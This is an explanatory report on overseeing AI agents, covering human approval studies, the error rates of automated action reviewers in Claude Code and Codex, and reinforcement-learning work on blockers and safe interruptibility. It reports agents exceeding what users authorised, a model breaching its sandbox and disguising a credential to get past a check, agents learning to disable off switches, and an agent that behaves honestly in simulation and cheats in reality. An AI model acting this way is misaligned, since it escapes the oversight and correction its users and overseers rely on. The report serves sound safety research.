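One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should come to zero. Running the supplied example again might not reveal it.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. After 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but often it was a general check, such as asking the agent to review its own code.

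In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In the other nine they produced that evidence, but five times they didn't understand what it meant, and four times they recognised the defect and failed to repair it. A gatekeeper therefore needs to know what might be wrong, find a test that would show it, and interpret the result correctly. A log of clicks and checks cannot show that a reviewer has done this.

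The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, whereas someone approving a single command usually has only seconds.

A recent failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Results also improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may explain some of the improvement. But reviewers at work seldom learn which harmful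 actions they approved, so they rarely get the same chance to improve.

In interviews with Dhanorkar and colleagues in July and August 2025, 17 experienced users of coding agents described similar habits in their daily work. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The users said they rarely watched an agent while it ran. When it finished, many skimmed its output or relied on passing tests as proof that the code was right. Some trusted the agent most on subjects they knew least about, and one had released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier.

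Others were stricter, and one said he read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary because there was more work than anyone could review in full. The shortcuts are reasonable for a prototype, but silent defects pass the tests, so someone who relies on tests alone will miss them.

### Better warnings and better prompts

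People heed some warnings more than others. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports how real users of Chrome and Firefox responded to browser security warnings. Most users turned back when warned about malware or phishing. Chrome users clicked through most warnings about faulty security certificates, while Firefox users more often heeded the equivalent warning. The design of a warning evidently matters, and so does how often it has been a false alarm. Malware warnings were rare and filled the page, whereas certificate warnings were often false alarms. The data do not show whether users were right to obey each time.

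Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better review screen could help people check agents' actions. In one of their examples, a user tells the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send them that file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the file with the earlier step where the agent copied the rows.

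Four groups of 20 people each used a different version of the screen, with progressively more help. The fourth version contained the same facts as the third, but it showed the user's instruction first, quoted directly, and then a single statement of the consequence, such as "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows." Participants could open the evidence behind that statement.

| What the reviewer sees | Malicious requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Median time per decision |
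|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instruction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information. Arranging it added about 8 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point decline. The arrangement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where each of the fuller screens led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

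The better screen also led people to block more harmless requests and took twice as long to read as the plain prompt. If people used it for all 10,000 actions in the previous section's example, 10 of them harmful, they would stop about 3 more harms than with the plain prompt, but they would also wrongly block about 580 more harmless actions and spend 47 more hours reading. If they used it only for the 100 actions that a filter had picked out, 8 of them harmful, they would stop 2 or 3 more harms, wrongly block about 5 more harmless actions and spend half an hour more reading. These estimates depend on the catch rates staying the same when harm is rare, which is doubtful. Even so, detailed screens seem best suited to a small number of well-chosen actions.

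A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected.

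Li and colleagues report a similar danger with security warnings, which often increased people's trust in the agent by making it seem more transparent. They recommend warnings that interrupt the work and are easy to check. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that a prompt should also show whether the user could undo the action.

Asking people to decide in advance has not solved the problem either. A third group in Yan's study set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the people who judged every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the prompt appeared. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among the people who judged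 every action.

That result fits poorly with the view that people always pay better attention when they see fewer prompts, since the rule-setters saw about 11 each and the others saw 18. Perhaps having set rules made people feel protected, although Yan did not test this. The comparison is imperfect because the rules determined which actions each person saw, and Yan recruited some of the rule-setters after random assignment had ended.

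### What the law assumes

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. This duty does not apply yet because, according to The National Law Review (2026), an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Many coding and shopping agents will probably fall outside the high-risk category.

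The article identifies deference as a problem, but reviewers who are aware of it may still defer. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants that the automatic checks were incomplete, but the participants still let most of the silent defects through. A company could give its reviewers training, a clear display and a stop button without finding out how many harmful actions they catch.

Ben Green made a broader version of this criticism before AI agents were common. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argued that people generally cannot perform the oversight that such policies expect of them. Requiring human review can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to use and shifting the blame for its errors to the reviewer. Green wanted public agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed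 oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

The newer experiments support his doubts about routine approval, but they don't show that people are useless overseers. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' experiment blocked three-quarters of the malicious requests when they had the relevant facts in front of them. Dhanorkar and colleagues add that much of the useful work happens before an agent acts, when people restrict its permissions or correct its plan. A catch rate for single commands doesn't measure that work. Reviewers who can override a system may also replace a good decision with a bad one if they have less information than the system does.

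One reason to require human approval holds even if the catch rate is low. Tang and colleagues argue that people should keep control of decisions such as accepting legal terms or disclosing personal data, because these involve value judgments and obligations that a machine should not take on for them. This is a good reason to ask users whether they want to accept a contract, but a weaker one for asking them to approve a long series of shell commands, where the only purpose is to catch mistakes.

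The evidence Green demands is practical to collect for approvals of that kind. An employer could put a dangerous but inert request into its reviewers' queue at an unannounced moment, as Anthropic did, and count how many reviewers refuse it. It would also need to count how many harmless requests they refuse and repeat the test late in a long session.

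## How are automated reviewers of agent actions built, and how often are they wrong?

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of harmful ones. It made errors far more often when outside researchers tested it on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

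### How an action reaches the classifier

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a bug and then clean up old branches. The agent first searches the project for the faulty code, which a fixed rule allows because searching changes nothing. Users can add their own rules, for example to allow a tool that formats code. Auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because such a rule would let the most dangerous commands skip review. According to Anthropic, in June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written their own rules for shell commands, and many of those rules were this broad.

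Next, the agent edits the faulty file. This edit needs no review because the file is inside the project folder, although the current version does review edits to a list of protected files.

Then the agent tries to delete branches on the server. No rule allows that command, so the harness sends it to the classifier. The harness also sends the classifier web requests, changes to files outside the project, and most other shell commands.

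The classifier is a general-purpose model that follows written instructions, unlike the blockers in some reinforcement-learning experiments, which learn from examples of human vetoes. Its instructions include more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, sending data to outsiders or switching off security checks. The classifier compares the action with these rules, looks for an exception, and then considers whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

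### Two stages and their error rates

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, answers only yes or no. If the filter flags an action, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower check runs on only a small share of them.

In March 2026 Anthropic published these error rates:

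| | Fast filter alone | Filter followed by slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed harms among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed harms among 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The real actions all came from Anthropic's employees.

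The slower check can only release actions that the filter has stopped, so it was bound to reduce wrongful blocks and add missed harms. If 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, the slower check prevents about 810 wrongful blocks and lets through about one more harm. That is worthwhile unless one missed harm is as bad as roughly 780 wrongful blocks, as losing a company's only copy of its customer records might well be.

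A designer may still prefer the slower check because users can abandon a reviewer that annoys them. OpenAI accepted a similar tradeoff for a model that reviews finished code, arguing that a slow or noisy safeguard "will be bypassed".

The 17% figure represents about nine missed actions out of 52. Even with a random sample of 52 harmful actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, and this sample was not random. Anthropic collected actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. It also used these cases to tune the fast filter, so the filter may do worse than 6.6% on new cases. The test is good evidence that the classifier misses some real harms, but it is too small to rank this classifier against another that misses 10% or 25%.

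### Mistaking what the user agreed to

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In one example, a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of changes proposed for a shared project. The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the project's history on the server, though the user had said nothing about overwriting history. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one.

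These errors are hard to remove because the classifier has to allow dangerous actions that the user really wants. If it ignored loosely worded consent, it would block more of these wanted actions. Anthropic tried changing the instructions, but every fix it tried did more harm than good.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in cases where consent was especially unclear. They wrote 128 requests for work on computer systems. Each stated the goal clearly but left the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk unclear. The agent proposed 253 actions that would change something, and 81.0% of the harmful ones went through.

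The classifier did not review about 37% of these 253 actions because they were edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. In clean-up tasks, when the usual command was unavailable, agents often edited the files that recorded a system's state, and 92.9% of the harmful actions in those tasks went through. Version control can restore such a file, but it may not undo what the edit caused in the meantime.

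Of the 160 actions that did reach the classifier, it blocked 29.7% of the harmful ones (a 70.3% miss rate) and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so on these tasks a block was no evidence that an action was harmful. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases and tested an early version of the classifier, and they do not regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's. But the gap between Anthropic's 17% and their 70% shows how much a miss rate depends on how clearly users express themselves.

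Clear limits also change what the agent proposes. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the request spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. With permission checks off, the agent overstepped in none of the runs where the request stated the limits and in 17.1% of the runs where it did not. Users rarely state limits in such detail, so the second figure is probably closer to normal use. However, Qu and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt an overeager agent.

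Anthropic's current instructions deal with the problem by requiring more precise consent. Anthropic says a user who wants a force-push must name the branch, because "you can force-push" is not specific enough. An approval normally covers one action unless the user says it should last. The classifier is meant to block some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user approves them. Users who want to take such an action must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

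### What the classifier is not shown

The classifier reads the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because the agent could write something persuasive but false, such as a claim that the user had already approved a deletion. It also removes the results of tool calls, such as the text of a web page, because an attacker could plant instructions in them.

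Anthropic compared this design with two others. When the classifier also read the agent's explanations and the tool results, it did worse on the overeager actions. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harms but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The user's words therefore let the classifier tell a useful deletion from a harmful one.

If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier cannot tell without the tool results whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in exchange for better protection against planted instructions.

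Anthropic has since restored some of the missing context from a source the agent does not write. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier. It also checks whether code is being shared to a public or private destination. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with invented attacks before and after Anthropic added context of this kind. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, including ones Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this is not the rate for ordinary use.

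What the user agreed to can also become unclear when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent's task comes from the first agent but appears where the user's request normally would, so a classifier could treat something the first agent came up with as the user's request. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before handing it over. It also reviews the second agent's actions as they happen and its whole record at the end. A problem found in the final review produces only a warning, because the actions have already run.

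### After a block

An agent normally keeps working after a block. It receives a reason, which in most current sessions is just the name of the rule, and an instruction to find a safer route without trying to get around the block. Anthropic calls this deny-and-continue. A wrongful block therefore does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way and the user may never have to step in.

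But an agent that can try again has more chances to get a harmful action through. If three attempts each had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 43% of the time. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figure is probably lower. Escalating to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session limits the risk.

That safeguard is weaker in unattended runs. These used to end at either limit, but Anthropic says the current version only blocks the action and lets the agent continue. This avoids losing a night's work to a few wrongful blocks, but stopping the run would give more protection against an agent that keeps trying.

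The number of blocks alone does not show how well the classifier works. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic post about three customers, the payroll software company Gusto reports that about 10% of its sessions included a block. The post presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a wrongful-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block, so Gusto would need to check how many of the blocked actions were harmful.

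### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar reviewer called Auto-review. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Auto-review reviews only actions that would exceed those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720, but Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

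OpenAI shows its reviewer more than Anthropic does. According to *Auto-review*, a page of OpenAI's product documentation, the reviewer reads the user's words, the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results. It can also look things up, though it seldom does. Only the agent's private reasoning is hidden from it. This reviewer could find out where "abc123" came from, but it is also exposed to the agent's arguments and to hostile text in a file. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same actions.

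Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, so it wrongly blocked at most about 0.9% of them. The true rate may be lower, since users sometimes approve harmful actions. Auto-review also caught 90.3% of invented overeager actions.

OpenAI's 90.3% came from invented cases and Anthropic's 83% from real ones, so the difference doesn't mean OpenAI's reviewer is better. Anthropic's own classifier did better on invented data leaks than on real overeager actions, though these were also different kinds of harm.

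Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one more try, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse it.

Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and that it should not be relied on to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions.

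### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic first released auto mode as a preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or if it had too little information about the user's systems. Auto mode started becoming the default on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. By 12 November, it was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, except for organisations using a special configuration for health data, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would start using auto mode by default on individual and team plans the following week.

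Anthropic justified the change partly with the experiment with 1,053 testers. It also relied on its comparison of flagged sessions, which found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those under manual approval. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic checked.

This comparison lacks random assignment, and both percentages are shares of only the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. If those systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would fall even if it prevented no harm. The percentages also don't measure how common serious harm is across all sessions.

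Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test attacks that plant instructions in material the agent reads. The company made 720 attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks off, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to stop.

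The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of what a reviewer can add. Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks by about two-thirds, from 19.03% when the model had full access to 5.83%. Anthropic paid for this test of a competitor's model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, said he would like more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem.

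Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reads every command, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Some customers in Vorwerck's post divide their work this way. An engineer at Gusto checks each action himself when the agent can change live infrastructure, and a manager at the health company Garner does not let auto mode approve messages to other people. These customers show how careful users can work with the classifier, but Anthropic chose them, and other users may be less careful.

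### From single actions to whole sequences

Harm that builds up over many permitted steps becomes a bigger risk when an agent works for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model, tested internally, that often kept looking for a way past restrictions when earlier models would usually have given up. In one test, its users told it to post results only on an internal messaging service. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results on a public website because the task instructions said to post them there.

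In another case, an automated check detected a login credential and blocked the model, which then disguised the credential to get past the check. OpenAI concluded that a reviewer must assess what a sequence of actions is leading to, as well as whether each action is allowed.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the agent seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. The company also trained the model to remember its instructions better, because it had found that its models tended to forget them during long runs.

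Claude Code's classifier reads the agent's earlier tool calls and the user's messages, so it has some view of the sequence of actions. But the software condenses conversations that grow too long, which may remove an instruction such as "don't push" from what the classifier reads. Anthropic therefore advises users to write a fixed rule for any limit that must hold.

OpenAI tested its new monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the agent had permission to stop on its machine. OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious evasion in the several weeks before it published the post. It gave no catch rate or false-alarm rate, but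 said that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it was still reducing unnecessary interruptions.

Reviewing whole sequences also makes the monitor's alerts harder for people to assess. A user who receives an alert after six hours has to work out what the agent was trying to do from a long record of its actions. OpenAI has made those records easier to inspect, but people in the browser-agent experiments missed errors even in the logs of much shorter tasks.

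## What does blocking do to an agent that is still learning?

Blocking lets an agent attempt a dangerous action without causing damage, but it also changes what the agent learns. A gatekeeper can accidentally train an agent to avoid useful work, or to take harmful actions that the gatekeeper fails to recognise.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Nobody tells it in advance which actions are good, so it has to find out by trying them. This is a problem when even one mistake is unacceptable. An agent that knows nothing about roads has to hit a pedestrian, or do something similar, and receive a low reward before it learns not to hit pedestrians.

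Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested in *Trial without Error* whether a human gatekeeper could prevent that first mistake. They thought letting an agent make its mistakes in a simulation was insufficient because, for many tasks, nobody can simulate people accurately enough. They also thought it was insufficient for the agent to start by imitating a careful person, because it would sometimes depart from the example, and further trial and error could bring dangerous behaviour back.

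### Block, substitute, penalise

In this scheme, a person reviews each action the agent proposes before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, meaning unacceptable even once, the person replaces it with a safe one. The agent then receives a penalty instead of its usual reward, which makes it less likely to propose the action again. In one variant, the gatekeeper vetoes the action instead of replacing it, and the agent receives the penalty and must choose again.

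Meanwhile, the software records each situation, the action the agent proposed, and whether the person blocked it. The researchers use these records to train a classifier, called the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. When the blocker performs well on records it was not trained on, it permanently replaces the person.

The researchers wanted the blocker to miss nothing, so they set a low blocking threshold and accepted that it would wrongly block some actions. If the threshold is too low for the agent to learn its task, the designer can raise it gradually until the agent can learn.

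They tested the scheme on three Atari video games, with a catastrophe defined for each:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

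Two of the researchers acted as human gatekeepers for about four hours per game, with the games slowed down so they could keep up. The blocker then supervised 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking did not appear to slow learning, and the blocked agents scored better than agents that received only penalties.

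The researchers chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment without any skill at the game, but many real harms are not like this. Even in Pong, the mistake that loses a point may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost, when nothing looks wrong yet. The fifty-fold reduction in Road Runner is also less impressive than it sounds, because the agent would still die about 100 times in a million frames.

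### Why penalties alone failed

The agents that received only penalties started out under a human gatekeeper, who then stopped blocking their actions. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty for a catastrophe was larger than all the reward an agent could earn in a game. The agents learned to avoid most catastrophes but kept causing some.

In Pong, the researchers traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it trains on new material. Once an agent avoids the bottom of the screen, its new experience no longer includes the penalty for going there. Training on that experience keeps changing the network, and eventually the agent goes back, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid the area.

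To check this explanation, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe with the blocker in place. The agent made about 12 attempts per 1,000 games while it was still learning, and about 3 when the researchers switched learning off. With learning off and the agent always choosing its top-ranked action, they saw none. Always choosing the top-ranked action did not reduce the attempts while learning was on, so random choices alone could not explain them.

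A good record is therefore a weaker reason to relax review while the agent is still training, because the next update may undo the behaviour that earned it. The blocked agent also forgot, but its lapses did no damage because its attempts were blocked, and it relearned from the penalty.

### How an agent found the blocker's blind spot

In the game Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The blocker probably allowed this because the screen looked different from its training examples. The agent's death rate rose almost to that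 of an agent with no oversight.

The agent could get past the blocker without understanding it. It tried actions partly at random, and training reinforced whatever scored well. The agent was penalized when the blocker caught a fatal action but earned extra points when the blocker missed one. A blocker's catch rate can therefore fall during training even if the blocker stays the same, because the agent increasingly proposes the harmful actions that get through.

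Human labelling errors caused part of the failure. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the labels on 20,000 training frames, then retrained the blocker, and the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They also suggest occasionally bringing the person back to label new kinds of behaviour.

The Pong blocker, by contrast, stopped every catastrophe, even when the researchers attached it to other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden area. But the forbidden area in Pong was always in the same place and easy to recognise, which is rarely true of harms outside a game.

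### Safer agents make blockers more expensive

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human work needed to train a blocker as follows:

labour = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes to learn from. The person therefore had to spend about 4.4 hours judging observations (0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds).

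The work was this quick only because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes so often. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that safe would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching.

The safer an agent already is, the more effort it takes to train a blocker for it, because it produces fewer examples of unsafe actions. A safe agent may still need a blocker, since its good behaviour may not carry over to a new environment. Training a blocker could be even harder for agents that learn from less experience, because they stop producing these examples sooner.

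As one solution, Saunders and colleagues suggest training the blocker on agents that seek out catastrophes in a setting where they do no harm, perhaps a simulation. The Pong blocker's success with other agents supports this idea, but the Road Runner results show that a blocker may fail if a later agent makes different mistakes. Saunders and colleagues also suggest that people could explain what makes an action catastrophic, so that the blocker needs fewer examples, or could watch only when the agent nears danger or enters an unfamiliar situation.

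Claude Code's classifier does not have to learn from blocked actions, but measuring its catch rate still requires harmful examples. Anthropic's test used 52 real cases. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and a person takes ten seconds to read each action, finding that many would take about 144 hours. Inventing cases is much faster, but they may not resemble what real agents do.

### When the interruption teaches the wrong lesson

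A gatekeeper can distort learning even if every intervention is justified. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important.

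An agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. It learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents learning together, and points out that installing an off switch is easier than training an agent not to avoid it.

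Whether an agent has this property depends on its learning algorithm. Orseau and Armstrong compare two standard ones, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both estimate how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation. After each action, they move the old estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus a discounted estimate for the next step:

- Q-learning's target: r + γ · (the estimate for the best next action)
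- Sarsa's target: r + γ · (the estimate for the next action actually taken)

Here r is the reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot has just gone outside, and its software treats the shutdown as an action forced on it. Q-learning updates the value of going outside using the best action available there, which is carrying a box for a reward of 1. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took next, which half the time was a shutdown worth 0. If we ignore the discount and any later rewards, Q-learning values going outside at 1 and Sarsa values it at 0.5, so only Sarsa learns to avoid the rain.

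Sarsa needs only a small correction. When someone interrupts the agent, the update uses the action the agent would have chosen itself. Both guarantees require the agent to keep exploring every action in every situation, so interruptions cannot be certain from the start, but they can become almost certain over time. Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data can also introduce a bias.

By contrast, the penalty in Saunders and colleagues' scheme is meant to make the agent learn from being stopped. Which approach is better depends on why the gatekeeper steps in. The agent should learn to avoid an action that is harmful in itself, but if the reason for the block is temporary, like rain, a penalty teaches the agent to give up useful work. Penalizing the agent after a wrongful block has the same effect, and the agent never sees the good result that would have corrected the mistake.

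### Agents that ignore the gatekeeper and agents that adapt

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested Q-learning, the ordinary and corrected versions of Sarsa, and evolution strategies, which search for the behaviour that earns the most total reward. In one small game, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and corrected Sarsa did not.

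An algorithm that ignores interruptions can also ignore damage the agent does to itself. In another game, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa learned to drink it because they ignored anything that changed their actions. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it. A designer can sometimes get the right behaviour in both games by having the algorithm treat the whisky's effects as part of the environment and the supervisor's interruptions as external to it.

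A third test more closely resembled reviewing actions before they happen. The agent could cheat at a task for extra reward, but the supervisor first ran the agent in a simulation and stopped the real attempt if it cheated there. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved honestly in the simulation and cheated in reality. Q-learning produced an agent that tried to cheat in both, so the supervisor kept stopping it. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably preferable, even though it earned less reward, because its repeated attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious.

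If a gatekeeper blocks fewer actions as training goes on, the agent may have stopped attempting harm, or it may have learned to get harmful actions past review. The only way to tell which is to check the actions the gatekeeper allowed.

These experiments used tiny environments and do not show how a language model would respond. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. Many current methods for training language models belong to this family.

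### From blocking to correcting robots

Later work on robots used human intervention mainly to speed up learning. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a person watched a robot arm practise and took over with a hand controller when it got stuck or was heading for trouble. The system stored the person's movements for the robot to learn from, and rewarded the robot only when it completed the task. A separate controller that limited the robot's movements provided much of the protection against damage.

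The robots learned most tasks in one to two and a half hours, then succeeded in every test run, usually 100 per task. The person intervened less as training went on, and eventually not at all. Without live corrections, but with up to ten times as many recorded demonstrations, the robot inserted a memory card in 48% of runs and never assembled a car dashboard. However, it learned to flip an object in a pan perfectly without corrections. The researchers considered live intervention impractical for one task, using a whip to knock a block out of a Jenga tower, and relied on demonstrations.

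These interventions can also create a bias, in the opposite direction from the warehouse example. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task for the robot, because the algorithm then overestimates how promising the robot's position was before the person stepped in, particularly early in training. They found that the robot improved faster when people made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that existing methods still assign credit wrongly in successful runs that include human help, because they treat every step the same way.

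Other methods use the intervention itself as a training signal. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that gives the robot a negative reward whenever a person starts to intervene. This works even if the person's correction is poor, but the person still has to intervene at the right moments. *Res-HIL* (2026) adjusts the reward based on when the person intervenes and uses the person's movements to teach the robot the correction.

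*UniIntervene++* also revives the idea of automating the human gatekeeper. A second agent decides when to take over, what to do and when to return control, and a person can still step in if it fails. Unlike the Atari blocker, the second agent keeps learning alongside the robot, so it may be able to adapt as the robot's mistakes change.

### Interventions while training language-model agents

Language-model agents can work for many hours on one task, too long for a person to approve every step. In *Interaction as Intelligence Part II*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had people check periodically on agents doing AI research tasks, in runs that could last more than 30 hours. If an agent was going wrong, the person could point out the mistake or suggest a strategy. The agent kept working and received the advice after its next action.

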